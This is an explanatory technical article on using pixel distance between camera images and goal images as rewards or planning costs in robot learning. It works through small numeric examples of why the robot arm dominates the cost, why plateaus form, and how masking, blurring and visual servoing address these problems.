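# Pixel-distance rewards for image goals, and why they fail when the scene or the camera changes

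## How a goal image becomes a reward

A goal image is a picture of a scene as it should look when a task is done, such as a cup on its coaster or a block in one corner of a table. Researchers in robot learning use goal images to tell a robot what to do. The simplest way to measure progress is to subtract the goal image from the robot's current camera image, pixel by pixel, and add up the squared differences. This sum is called the pixel distance. A planning algorithm can minimise it as a cost, and a reinforcement learning algorithm can learn by trial and error to maximise its negative as a reward.

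### Why a picture, and what it fixes

The usual alternative is to write the reward by hand. This is easy in a simulator, where the program already has the position of every object, but a physical robot has to get that information from its sensors. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists approaches from earlier work: building a vision system to detect the objects, writing task-specific rules that turn pixels into a score, or fitting sensors to every environment. It describes many of these as manual and tedious. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) give examples of sensors, such as thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to measure the state of a door. Each new task needs its own set. They also point out that learning straight from camera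 images is attractive because it doesn't require building a perception system, but a hand-written reward often requires one anyway.

A goal image avoids all of this. *Rearrangement* (2020), which proposes a benchmark where a robot must bring a room into a given state, notes that a user can set the goal "simply by taking a picture". In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) add that a camera image always has the same number of pixels, while a list of object positions changes length with the number of objects on the table.

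People used to make goal images by arranging the scene by hand and photographing it, but image generators can now make them too. The RoboTwin set of robot tasks comes without goal images, so *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) gives an image-editing model the robot's first camera view and the written instruction, and the model redraws the view with the task completed. A review step then catches and repairs bad images.

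A goal photograph specifies everything in view, including details the user doesn't care about. Someone who photographs a fork to the right of a plate wants only that arrangement, but the image also records where the plate stood on the table, where the arm had stopped and how the shadows fell. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) describe a goal image as a single instance of success, when the user has a whole space of successful outcomes in mind. They therefore trained a classifier to recognise success from a handful of examples. Their pixel-distance baseline used five example images and scored each state against the nearest one, which widened the target from one scene to five. *RT-Sketch* (2024), which uses hand-drawn sketches as goals, likewise calls goal images an over-specified modality.

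A goal image can also specify too little. *Rearrangement* gives two examples. An object that is out of view in the goal image could be in any hidden place and still match it, and an image is a poor way to ask for one object to be inside another.

### The formula, and a small scene

Let $I_p$ be the brightness of pixel $p$ in the current image, $G_p$ the brightness of the same pixel in the goal image, and $N$ the number of pixels. Pixel distance comes in three forms:

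$$S=\sum_{p=1}^{N}(I_p-G_p)^2 \qquad M=\frac{S}{N} \qquad R=\sqrt{S}$$

$S$ is the sum of squared errors, $M$ the mean squared error (MSE) and $R$ the Euclidean or L2 distance. For colour images the sum also runs over the three colour channels. Authors use these terms loosely, and "L2" in a robotics paper can refer to $S$ or $R$. *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) uses "pixel distance cost" for the distance in the image between a marked point on an object and its target position, not for the difference between two whole images.

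In this worked example, the camera produces a 64×64 greyscale image, the resolution that Finn and Levine (2016) used in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*. Brightness runs from 0 to 1. A robot arm covers 40×10 pixels and an object covers 4×4, and each differs in brightness from the uniform table by 0.5. That makes 400 pixels of arm, 16 of object and 3,680 of bare table.

Suppose the arm is in the same place in both images and the object does not overlap its goal position. Sixteen pixels show the object where the goal image shows table, and another sixteen show table where the goal image shows the object. Each of these 32 pixels adds 0.5² = 0.25 to $S$, so $S$ = 8, $M$ = 8/4096 ≈ 0.002 and $R$ ≈ 2.83.

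All three forms rank single images in the same order, since each increases with $S$, but they can rank trajectories differently when an algorithm sums them over time. For example, if one trajectory has two frames with $S$ = 8 and 8, and another has two frames with $S$ = 0 and 18, the sums of $S$ are 16 and 18, which favours the first trajectory. The sums of $R$ are about 5.66 and 4.24, which favours the second. The square root reduces the penalty for one badly wrong frame relative to several slightly wrong ones.

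Dividing by $N$ doesn't change the ranking of images, but it does change the reward's weight relative to other terms in the objective. For instance, Singh and colleagues used an algorithm that maximises the reward plus a bonus for random behaviour. Switching such a system from $S$ to $M$ on a 64×64 image shrinks the reward by a factor of 4,096 while the bonus stays the same.

### Pixel distance as a reward at every step

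In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions, for one task with one reward function. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single policy that also takes a goal as input. The agent is rewarded for reaching that goal, so the reward is a function $r(s,g)$ of the state $s$ and the goal $g$. Training maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards over many goals. If it works, the user can supply a new goal without retraining. When the agent observes through a camera, $s$ is the current image and $g$ is the goal image.

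*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, compares two common choices for $r$. The first is 1 if the state accomplishes the goal and 0 otherwise. This reward is faithful to the task but sparse, so the agent has nothing to learn from until it happens to succeed. The second is the negative distance between state and goal after both are mapped into a common space, which gives the agent a signal at every step. Pixel distance is the case where the mapping leaves the images unchanged.

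Even a success-or-failure reward on images needs a distance to determine when a state has reached the goal, because two camera frames almost never match exactly. In *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the reward is 0 until a distance $d(s,g)$ falls below a threshold, at which point the agent receives 1 and the episode ends.

The per-step version works as follows. After each action the robot takes a new image $s'$, and the program computes $r=-M(s',g)$. The algorithm trains a function $Q(s,a,g)$, its estimate of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$, by pulling it toward

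$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a',g)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The policy then picks actions with high $Q$. In the small scene, counting only the object's pixels and using $S$, each step with the object out of place costs 8. Over fifty steps without discounting, a policy that never moves the object collects −400, and one that gets it home after ten steps collects −80.

Because the reward depends only on two images, the program can also recompute it for a stored step with a different goal image. Hindsight experience replay does this kind of relabelling in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. It replaces a step's goal with a state that the robot reached later on the same trajectory, so a failed attempt at one goal can be used to learn another. The original method uses a sparse reward. To run it as a baseline from images alone, without object positions, Nair and colleagues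 used pixel-wise MSE over the whole image as the reward instead.

### Pixel distance as a planner's cost

The other use leaves the goal out of training. A video-prediction model is a network that predicts future camera images from the current image and a sequence of actions. Ebert and colleagues collected 35,000 trajectories of a robot pushing and picking up objects at random, then trained the network to minimize the L2 error between its predicted images and the recorded ones. The same error can later be used to score the model's predictions against a goal image. Nobody labels the data as good or bad, and the goal is needed only when someone gives the robot a task. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) also stresses this advantage.

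A planner turns these predictions into behaviour. It is a procedure that samples action sequences, predicts their outcomes, scores them with a cost, executes the first action of the best one and then replans. Most of the planners here search with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which needs no gradients. One cycle runs like this:

1. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences, each a few steps long, from a Gaussian distribution. Ebert and colleagues redraw any action outside a permitted range, which keeps the model on the kind of input it met in training.
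2. The video-prediction model produces, for each sequence, the images that the camera would record if the robot carried it out.
3. The planner computes the pixel distance between the predicted images and the goal image. This is the sequence's cost.
4. It keeps the few sequences with the lowest cost, fits a new Gaussian to them and draws a fresh batch from that. The new batch clusters around what worked. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
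5. The robot executes the first action of the best sequence.
6. The camera takes a new image, and the cycle starts again from there, so a wrong prediction can do only limited damage before the planner sees its result.

Finn and Levine describe an early system of this type, although it used no goal image and scored action sequences by whether a marked pixel would land on its target. Before the first action, their planner ran four rounds, drawing 40 sequences in each and keeping 10. After that it had time for only one round of 20, because it issued a new command about every 200 milliseconds. It looked three steps ahead, or about 800 milliseconds.

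Ebert and colleagues point out that a planner that replans from scratch may find a push best at one step and a grasp best at the next, and alternate between them without making progress. They instead start each search from the previous best sequence, minus the action already executed, and sample narrowly around it. Only the final step keeps its full spread, since the old plan has no action for it.

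Planners still use this cycle in 2026, with more computation. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) draws 300 sequences in each of 15 rounds, keeping 10 each time, which comes to 4,500 predicted futures per decision. The main change is in steps 2 and 3, where current planners mostly predict and compare embeddings, arrays of numbers that a network computes from an image, without producing pixels. Planners also differ in how often they replan. The planner in *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) replans after every action, while the one in *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) executes all 25 planned steps before replanning.

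In reinforcement learning, a bad distance shapes the policy during training, and the policy carries the effects into every later task. In planning, it misdirects one search, and a better cost can replace it the same day without changing the prediction model. But a planner is more vulnerable when a useful step temporarily increases the distance to the goal. A $Q$-function can, in principle, learn that such a step leads to higher reward much later, while a planner with a three-step horizon has only the cost of what lies three steps ahead.

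### The test that a reward has to pass

Pixel distance is zero when the current image equals the goal image and positive otherwise, so the goal always gets the best score. This property alone doesn't make the distance useful for search, because a function that returns 0 at the goal and 1 at every other state also has it but gives no guidance toward the goal.

A planner needs to rank the states it can reach, nearly all of which fall short of the goal. If $D(s)$ is how far state $s$ is from the outcome the person intended, and $c(s)$ is its cost, then the cost ranks states correctly when $c(s_1)<c(s_2)$ whenever $D(s_1)<D(s_2)$. In the small scene, if the person wants the object on a particular spot, a state with the object 10 pixels away should have a lower cost than a state with it 20 pixels away, wherever the arm is.

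Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, tested how well distance to a goal image matches the length of the path to the goal, using embeddings instead of raw pixels. In their DotWall task, a ball has to reach a goal in a room divided by a wall with one doorway. They rendered the ball at every permitted position, computed the mean squared error between each embedding and the goal's, and checked how often this cost ordered positions the same way as the length of the shortest permitted path. Across 16 cases with unfamiliar wall layouts, the two agreed 71.9% of the time, compared with about half for random ordering. A small network trained to correct the cost raised agreement to 85.8%.

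The planner also ran on the original layout, with the same prediction model and search settings under both costs. It succeeded in 27 of 50 trials with the uncorrected cost and in 49 with the corrected one. Most of the gain came in the 23 trials where the wall blocked the direct path, in which successes rose from 4 to 22. The uncorrected cost was often a good guide near the goal, but farther away it could favour a ball just across the wall from the goal, which looks close in the image but is a long way off by the doorway.

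How strictly to apply the test is debatable. Hara and Suzuki use a looser version. They judge success by whether the hand and the objects end up within a few centimetres of their goal positions, so they require the distance only to separate states near the goal that differ by about that tolerance, not to match physical distance everywhere. This suits their trials, which start at most 25 steps from a goal reached in a recorded demonstration. They leave mazes and walls out of scope. A robot that starts farther away, or has to go around something, needs the ordering to hold over a wider range.

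Raw pixel distance can fail even in a very simple setting. *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) plots it over a successful run in which a point moves to a target in a walled arena, arriving after four seconds. The distance stays at the same noisy level until the point is close, so it doesn't show that the point is getting nearer. Even after arrival it never drops to zero, because the frames never match exactly. Having a robot arm in view also biases the distance. Ebert and colleagues report that a planner that minimizes this distance commonly moves the arm to its place in the goal image and disregards the smaller objects.

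## Why the robot arm outweighs the object

Pixel distance adds one term for every pixel, so whatever covers more of the image contributes more terms. When a robot handles small objects, its arm is nearly always in the camera's view and is usually much bigger than the objects. In the small scene from the previous section, the 40×10 arm covers 400 pixels and the 4×4 object covers 16, so the arm contributes 25 times as many terms.

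### Area and contrast

Suppose an item covers $A$ pixels and differs in brightness from the table by $c$. If it stands in the wrong place, clear of the right one, then $A$ pixels show the item where the goal image shows table, and another $A$ pixels show table where the goal image shows the item. Each of these adds $c^2$, so the item's contribution to the sum of squared errors $S$ is

$$2Ac^2$$

For the object this is 2 × 16 × 0.25 = 8. For the arm it is 2 × 400 × 0.25 = 200.

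The arm can outweigh the object even when it is only slightly out of place. If it slides one pixel across its width, 360 of its 400 pixels still match the arm in the goal image. The mismatch is a strip of 40 pixels along one edge, where the goal image shows arm and the current image shows table, and a strip of 40 along the other edge, where the goal image shows table and the current image shows arm. These 80 pixels add 80 × 0.25 = 20 to the pixel distance, two and a half times what an object entirely in the wrong place adds. Each further pixel adds another 20 until the arm is ten pixels out, where it no longer overlaps its goal position and its contribution levels off at 200.

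Contrast is squared, so a low-contrast object adds very little to the sum. An object that differs from the table by 0.1 instead of 0.5 adds only 0.32 when it is out of place. Painting the object a stronger colour increases its contribution, but not enough to match the arm's. The arm has 25 times the area, so the object would need five times the arm's contrast, which is 2.5 on a scale that ends at 1. Doubling the camera's resolution doesn't help either, because it multiplies both areas by four and leaves the ratio at 25.

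The same formula applies to shadows. If the arm casts a shadow as large as itself that darkens the table by 0.1, a misplaced shadow adds 2 × 400 × 0.01 = 8, as much as the misplaced object. At 0.2, it adds 32. The shadow moves with the arm, so it adds to the penalty for moving the arm.

### Why the best policy leaves the object alone

The goal still has the lowest cost of any state, but the cost can rank the other states wrongly. Suppose the robot has delivered the object but its arm has stopped one pixel to the side of its goal pose, for a cost of 20. In another state, the object has never moved but the arm is exactly in its goal pose, for a cost of 8. The second state has the lower cost, even though anyone who wanted the object moved would call it a failure and the first a success.

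The ranking is worse while the robot is pushing the object, because the arm has to leave its goal pose to do so. Once the arm no longer overlaps that pose, the cost rises from 8 to 208.

Suppose the arm starts in its goal pose, and the whole push, including the trip out and back, takes ten steps at a cost of 208 each. After that everything matches and the cost is 0. Staying put costs 8 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two totals are

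$$\text{stay: } \frac{8}{1-0.99}=800 \qquad \text{push: } 208\times\frac{1-0.99^{10}}{1-0.99}\approx 1{,}989$$

A perfect learner therefore stays put. More data or a larger network would only bring a real learner closer to that policy. The figure of 208 is slightly too high for the first and last steps, when the arm overlaps its goal pose, but the push would have to average less than 84 per step to be better than staying put.

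Without discounting, the push lowers the total reward by 2,080 once and raises it by 8 at every step, so it helps only in episodes longer than 260 steps. With only the object's pixels counted, as in the previous section, a robot that finished the same task in ten steps was well ahead after fifty, so the arm's pixels cause the whole reversal.

Pushing the object beats staying put only if the discount factor is very close to 1. A push of $n$ steps is better when $208(1-\gamma^n)<8$, or $\gamma^n>25/26$. At $\gamma=0.99$, pushing is better only if it takes three steps or fewer. A ten-step push needs $\gamma$ above about 0.996, and the learner must then estimate rewards hundreds of steps ahead.

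A planner with a short horizon reaches the same result for a simpler reason. Suppose it looks five steps ahead and adds up the cost of every predicted frame. The total is 40 if the arm stays put and about 1,040 for any sequence that sends the arm to the object. The planner therefore does nothing, even if its predictions are perfect and its search is exhaustive. Replanning doesn't help, because the scene hasn't changed and the planner chooses the same plan again.

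If the arm starts away from its goal pose, the robot moves, but to the wrong place. Suppose the task is to carry an object from A to B, and the goal image shows the arm at B. Grasping the object at A leaves the cost at 208, while going straight to B without the object lowers it to 8 and puts the robot in the situation of the worked example.

### Arm matching in experiments

Ebert and colleagues report something close to this. As the previous section mentioned, they found planners that match the arm and disregard small objects. They blame the large items in the image, naming both the arm and shadows. They don't say how often this happens, but it is why they turned to other ways of specifying goals.

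*Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025) describes a planner that sums the pixel distance over all predicted frames. This works for a task with a single sub-goal, such as pressing a button, which mostly requires putting the arm in the right place. When the robot has to take an object from A to B, this cost usually sends the robot directly to B. The system therefore adds a second cost that identifies the current sub-goal, such as the bottle before the grasp and the bowl after it.

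Xie and colleagues show this behaviour on a physical arm that had to arrange two objects. With pixel distance as the cost, the planner moved the arm toward its position in an example image and didn't perform the task. Using five example images instead of one mainly gave the planner more arm poses to match. Distances between features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, led to the same failure. The group also compared the costs along a successful trajectory, which the planner had found using their learned success classifier. Pixel distance fell much less than the classifier's cost, even though each frame was closer to success than the last. They had placed the arm at random in the classifier's training images to teach it to ignore the arm.

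The clearest breakdown of such a cost comes from embeddings, not raw pixels. Liu and Ding (2026), in *DOCK*, took 360 states from simulated manipulation tasks, ran 300 candidate action sequences from each, and compared the resulting images with the goal image using DINOv3, a pretrained image network that turns an image into a grid of vectors. They then divided the cost according to what each grid cell showed:

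| Region | Share of the cost |
|---|---|
| Background | 64.12% |
| Robot | 33.09% |
| Object | 2.80% |

The variation between candidates decides their ranking, and the object's share of it was even smaller, at 0.31%. These shares don't carry over directly to pixel distance. An unchanged background pixel adds nothing to a pixel sum, but each vector in such a grid depends on the whole image, so a moving arm can change the vectors for the background. Still, the ratio of robot to object, about 12 to 1, shows that the imbalance can persist when a modern embedding replaces pixels.

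### Simple remedies and their limits

In the small scene, each of the obvious repairs changes the total penalty for a ten-step push. The table uses a discount factor of 0.99. The penalty for leaving the object alone is 8 per step, or 800 in total, in every row. In the rows without an arm in the goal image, these figures apply only if the arm has left the camera's view.

| Set-up | Cost per step of the push | Total for the push | Cheaper choice |
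|---|---|---|---|
| Arm in the goal image | 208 | 1,989 | leave the object |
| No arm in the goal image | 108 | 1,033 | leave the object |
| No arm in the goal image, exact arm mask | 8 | 76 | push |
| No arm in the goal image, arm mask one pixel off | 18 | 172 | push |

**Goal images without the arm.** If the goal image leaves out the arm, the user doesn't have to pose the robot for the photograph, and the robot has no arm pose to match. But any visible arm now differs from the bare table in the goal image, which adds 400 × 0.25 = 100 to the distance wherever the arm is. The robot can remove that 100 by moving its arm out of view.

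In *Know Thyself*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) gave planners goal images that showed the object in place and no robot. The planners that used pixel distance tended to pull the arm back toward its base. To rule out bad predictions as the cause, they repeated the test with a simulator supplying the true outcome of every action. The robot had to push one of three objects 10 cm and bring it within 1 cm of its goal pose. The planner succeeded in 16% of 100 tasks with pixel distance, and in 95% when the arm's pixels were excluded. In five further trials, the goal image showed a human arm finishing a push. The planner failed all five with pixel distance and completed all five with the arms masked.

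**Masking the arm.** Hu and colleagues located the arm without any learning. The robot's joint sensors give its pose, the manufacturer supplies a 3D model, and a calibrated camera makes it possible to project that model into the image as a mask. Their cost then has two parts:

$$\lambda\,\lVert \hat r-r_g\rVert+\lVert \hat o_w-o_{w,g}\rVert$$

The first part compares the predicted robot pose $\hat r$ with a goal pose $r_g$, and the second compares the pixels outside the mask, $\hat o_w$, with those of the goal image, $o_{w,g}$. The designer now chooses the weight $\lambda$, which no longer depends on how big the arm looks. For pushing, $\lambda$ was 0. For picking and placing, the distance of the hand from its goal position was added, scaled to count about as much as the pixels. With the hand term alone, the robot positioned its arm and ignored the block.

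Their main experiment moved the system to a robot that it had not seen in training, and varied the prediction model and the cost separately. The entries are successful pushes:

| Prediction model | Cost | Simulated Fetch arm | Physical Franka arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pixel distance | 0/20 | 0/30 |
| Robot-aware | Pixel distance | 0/20 | 0/30 |
| Standard | Arm masked | 12/20 | 6/30 |
| Robot-aware | Arm masked | 18/20 | 22/30 |

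A better prediction model did not help as long as the cost included the arm. Changing only the cost produced some successes, but the physical robot needed both changes.

Pixel distance did much better in two other tests. With a standard model trained on several kinds of robot, it succeeded in 11 of 30 pushes on the Franka. On the robot that had supplied the training data, it succeeded in 86 of 100 simulated pushes, against 92 for the masked version. The simulated Fetch test, where pixel distance failed all 20 pushes, had the same set-up except that the robot was unfamiliar. The cost therefore doesn't always produce arm matching. Success was also easier to reach than in the test with true outcomes, since the block only had to end within 5 cm of its goal instead of 1 cm, which may partly explain why pixel distance scored so far above 16%.

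A mask also has to line up with the arm. If it sits one pixel to the side, the exposed strip of 40 arm pixels adds 40 × 0.25 = 10 to the distance, more than the object's 8. A perfect learner would still push, as the table shows, but a planner that looks five steps ahead would do better by withdrawing the arm. For older recordings made on other robots, Hu and colleagues had to recover the camera's position by marking the gripper by hand in a few dozen images per viewpoint. The projected mask also leaves the arm's shadow exposed.

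Occlusion is harder to deal with. When the arm covers the object, the mask hides 16 of the 32 mismatched pixels and the cost drops from 8 to 4, though the object has not moved. An arm lying across both the object and its goal position would score 0. Hu and colleagues noted this problem but found that their search usually got past it. Adding a second camera raised pick-and-place successes from 8 to 14 out of 20. *ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020), which segments the objects before computing an embedding, reports that plain segmentation performed poorly when the arm hid the object.

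With the arm masked, the remaining objects are still weighted by area. Knocking an 8×8 bowl out of place adds 32 to the pixel distance, four times what delivering the 4×4 object removes. With an exact mask, the distance at each step of the push is 8, the same as for doing nothing, until the object begins to overlap its goal position. The next section covers this plateau.

If the robot withdraws its arm from view before every photograph, no image contains the arm and there is nothing to mask. Hu and colleagues point out that a robot which checks its progress after each action must then enter the scene, act and leave at every step. This is extremely slow and rules out tasks that need continuous motion. A partly completed carry also can't be scored, because an object in the gripper would leave the view with the arm.

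To measure how much the arm matters, Liu and Ding rendered 21 placement tasks in a simulator with and without the robot, starting from the same states, and planned with DINOv3 embedding distance as the cost. The planner solved 3 tasks with the arm visible and 8 without it. With the object's true distance from its goal as the cost, it solved 15, so the arm explains part of the shortfall in these tasks and the rest comes from elsewhere in the image or from the embedding.

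**Scoring only the last frame.** A planner can ignore the costs along the way and judge each action sequence by its final predicted image. *VisuoSpatial Foresight for Physical Sequential Fabric Manipulation* (2021) did this for cloth, using the L2 distance between the final predicted colour-and-depth image and the goal image. In the small scene, a planner that looks eleven steps ahead would compute a final cost of 0 for pushing and 8 for doing nothing, so it would push.

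The horizon has to cover the whole push and the arm's return. With a five-step horizon, the last frame shows the arm in mid-push, at a pixel distance of 208. With a longer horizon, the model has to predict more frames for each candidate, and errors build up because it predicts each frame from its own previous one. Even when the horizon is long enough, the arm still outweighs the object. A sequence that delivers the object but returns the arm one pixel off has a pixel distance of 20 and ranks below one that does nothing.

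Many planners compromise by giving the last frame extra weight. In tests on a physical robot, *MaskViT* (2022), a video-prediction model, planned ten steps ahead and weighted the final step ten times as heavily as each earlier step. Including the earlier steps was meant to make the robot finish quickly. In the small scene, with an eleven-step horizon, this weighting gives a total of 160 for staying put and 2,080 for the push. The final frame would need a weight above 250 for the push to have the lower total.

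## Pixel distance as an object approaches its goal position

With the arm out of the picture, only the object affects the cost, and the cost should fall as the object nears its goal position. It does, but only over a very short distance. In the small scene, slide the 4×4 object $d$ pixels sideways from its goal position. As with the arm, this leaves a mismatched strip along each edge, here of $4d$ pixels, so while the two positions overlap

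$$S=2\times 4d\times 0.25=2d \qquad (d\le 4)$$

The pixel distance is 2, 4, 6 and 8 at offsets of one to four pixels. It stays at 8 for larger offsets, even at fifty pixels, because once the object's current and goal positions no longer overlap, how far apart they are doesn't affect the sum. A range like this, where the pixel distance is constant and gives no direction, is called a plateau.

Pixel distance is constant for almost all positions of a small object. A 4×4 object can occupy 61 × 61 = 3,721 positions in a 64×64 image, and it overlaps its goal position in only 49 of them. In the other 3,672, nearly 99%, the pixel distance is 8. The distance falls only once the object overlaps its goal position, so smaller objects must get closer before it changes. They also contribute least to the sum. A higher-resolution camera doesn't help, because doubling the resolution doubles both the object's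 width and its offset in pixels.

### Searching on a plateau

Suppose the object is 20 pixels from its goal position, and the robot can push it at most two pixels per step. A planner with a five-step horizon can bring it no closer than 10 pixels, so every action sequence it samples has the same pixel distance to the goal image. The cross-entropy method still keeps ten sequences as the best and draws the next batch around them. Because the sequences are tied, the method picks those ten arbitrarily, so the search narrows onto an arbitrary push. Exact ties are rare in practice because a video-prediction model makes small errors all over the frame, and the ranking then depends on those errors.

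If the object leaves the camera's view, the cost drops from 8 to 4, as it does when a masked arm covers the object, so the planner can lower the cost by sweeping the object off the table. Uncertain predictions also lower the cost. A network trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes when the outcome is uncertain. If a push could leave the object in any of four separate places, the predicted image shows four faint copies, each with a quarter of the contrast. Together they add 4 × 16 × 0.125² = 1, and the empty goal position adds 4, for a total of 5. A push with a predictable result still has a cost of 8. The planner therefore favors pushes whose outcome the model can't predict.

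A learned value function can do better because it isn't tied to a short horizon. If the reward is −8 for every step until the object arrives and 0 afterwards, with a discount factor of 0.99, a state 20 steps from the goal is worth about −146 and a state 21 steps away about −152. The value is higher in the closer state even though the reward is the same in both.

The algorithm can only learn that slope after the robot has pushed the object into one of the 49 overlapping positions, which at first happens by luck. Until then every action earns −8. On the plateau, pixel distance is equivalent to the sparse success-or-failure reward it was meant to replace, with overlap counting as success. Hindsight relabelling partly solves this by treating the last image of an episode as the goal. If the object moved during the episode, it will overlap its final position in some earlier steps. An episode in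 which the robot never touched the object teaches nothing about pushing, because the object is already at the relabelled goal.

### The wrong object in the right place

A second object makes the problem worse. The first object again has a contrast of 0.5 with the table and is out of place. The second is the same size, has a contrast of 0.4, and is already in its goal position. The cost is 8, all from the first object.

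Now the robot picks up the second object and puts it where the first one belongs. The two objects differ by 0.1 in pixel value, so that position adds only 16 × 0.01 = 0.16. The second object's position is now empty, which adds 16 × 0.16 = 2.56, and the misplaced first object still adds 4. The total pixel distance falls to 6.72, although two objects are now in the wrong place instead of one.

The cost falls further, to 0.32, if the robot puts the first object into the gap, which leaves the two objects swapped. The correct arrangement with the first object one pixel off has a cost of 2, so the swap scores better. Lifting the second object out and setting it on an open part of the table raises the cost from 0.32 to 6.72, so a planner with a short horizon will leave the objects swapped.

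The two colours don't have to be very close for this to happen. For two objects of area $A$ and contrasts $c_1$ and $c_2$, moving the second from open table onto the first one's goal position changes the cost by

$$-2A\,c_1c_2$$

The change in cost is negative whenever both objects are brighter than the table, or both darker. With colour images, the product of the contrasts becomes a sum over the three channels. A pure red and a pure blue block on a black table share no colour channel, so the sum is zero. On a white table, both blocks are darker than the table in the green channel, so covering the red block's place with the blue one lowers the cost. Similar colours matter for the final state because the cost of a complete swap is $2A(c_1-c_2)^2$, which shrinks quickly as the contrasts approach each other.

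### Why the set of images is rough

The squared distance $S$ used so far rises linearly with offset until the plateau, but its square root $R$ rises fastest at the start. At offsets of one to four pixels, $R$ is 1.41, 2, 2.45 and 2.83, so half of its rise happens in the first pixel.

Donoho and Grimes (2005), in *Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space*, worked out the general case by treating an image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. As an object slides across the scene, its image traces a path through that space, and the images of all its possible positions form a surface, called a manifold. When a disk with a sharp edge moves by a small distance $r$, the area where the two images differ grows in proportion to $r$, so the Euclidean distance between them grows in proportion to $\sqrt{r}$.

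A path like this has infinite length. If a shift is cut into $n$ equal steps, each step has a length proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the total length is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ and grows without limit as the steps get finer. In the small scene, a single four-pixel jump covers a distance of 2.83, while four one-pixel steps cover 4 × 1.41 = 5.66. Donoho and Grimes conclude that translating any image with edges gives a set that is continuous but not differentiable.

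The plateau also occurs without sharp edges. For a smooth image scaled to length 1, Donoho and Grimes find that the distance levels off at $\sqrt{2}$ once the two copies have separated. In the small scene, the object alone has length $\sqrt{16\times0.25}=2$, so the plateau is $2\sqrt{2}\approx2.83$, the value found above.

Images of an object at different positions can be treated as points on a surface. The length of the shortest path along that surface does not plateau as pixel distance does. For smooth images, it is proportional to how far the object has moved. The same is true of images with sharp edges once they are blurred and the lengths rescaled. However, measuring the length requires images of the positions in between, and the proportionality can fail when several objects have to avoid each other or when one hides another.

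In *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005) study registration, which here means working out an object's position from an image of it. The textbook approach is Newton's method, which starts from a guessed position, computes how the image would change for a small move, and solves for the move that explains the difference. This requires a derivative, but when the object has sharp edges there isn't one, and any estimate of it depends on the size of the move. When they fitted flat planes to the surface around the image of a disk, over neighbourhoods of size 1/4 and 1/8, the two planes differed by about 30 degrees. Newton's method therefore fails in general. In real images, the planes keep twisting down to the finest scale the pixels allow.

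The planners described so far don't need a derivative. The steep slope next to the goal helps them, but the plateau makes planning harder. Both cause problems for a controller that follows the derivative.

### Blurring, and what it costs

The standard fix is to blur both images before subtracting them. Blurring spreads the object over a larger area, so its copies in the two images overlap from farther away. It also removes the sharp edges, so the derivative exists again. The table gives the approximate pixel distance in the small scene before and after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of four pixels.

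| Offset in pixels | Sharp images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.59 |

Blurring the images widens the useful region from four pixels to about sixteen, but makes the cost less precise near the goal. A one-pixel error accounts for a quarter of the sharp cost's full range and only 1.4% of the blurred cost's. The blurred cost is therefore almost the same for a nearly placed object as for a perfectly placed one, and a small prediction error elsewhere in the image is enough to reverse their order. Blurring also makes it easier for the wrong object to lower the cost. With sharp images, the second object lowers the cost only once it overlaps the first one's goal position, whereas with blurred images the cost starts to fall while the second object is still some distance away.

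Coarse-to-fine comparison starts with a wide blur, moves the object close to the goal, then narrows the blur and repeats. In the small scene, the four-pixel blur would have to bring the object within three pixels of the goal, where the sharp cost can guide it the rest of the way. Wakin and colleagues show that Newton's method works if it narrows the blur in this way, and their analysis suggests halving the width each time. Engineers had already been using such schemes since the early 1980s, after finding by trial that single-scale registration failed.

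No amount of blur helps when the object starts very far from its goal. At 20 pixels from the goal, the blurred cost is as flat as the unblurred cost, and a blur wide enough to reach across the image would merge the object with everything around it.

### Steering a camera by pixel difference

Roboticists have long used pixel distance in visual servoing, where a robot uses camera images to control its own motion. Pixel distance suits this task much better than pushing objects. Typically the camera is mounted on the robot's hand, and the robot must move it to the pose from which a target photograph was taken. The arm is out of view and the scene stays still, so the whole image shifts together and every textured patch helps indicate which way to move. A lone 4×4 object on a bare table provides much less information.

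Classical systems pick out points or lines in the image and track them. Direct visual servoing skips this step and compares whole images. According to Mithun, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *Student Mixture Model Based Visual Servoing*, the first systems of this kind used image brightness only indirectly. Collewet, Marchand and Chaumette (2008), in *Visual servoing set free from image processing*, began a series of papers on what became known as photometric visual servoing. As Collewet and Marchand (2010), in *Luminance*, describe it, the brightness of every pixel serves as the measurement, which greatly simplifies the image processing. The control law is

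$$v=-\lambda L^{+}(I-G)$$

where $v$ is the camera's velocity in its six directions of movement and rotation, $I$ the current image, $G$ the target image and $\lambda$ a positive constant that sets the speed. The matrix $L$ has a row for each pixel and gives the change in that pixel's brightness for a small movement in each direction. The program computes it from the local slope of the brightness and from the depth of the scene, since nearby points move more in the image than distant ones. $L^{+}$ is its pseudo-inverse, which finds the velocity that best cancels the difference in the least-squares sense. The robot moves a little, takes a new image and repeats.

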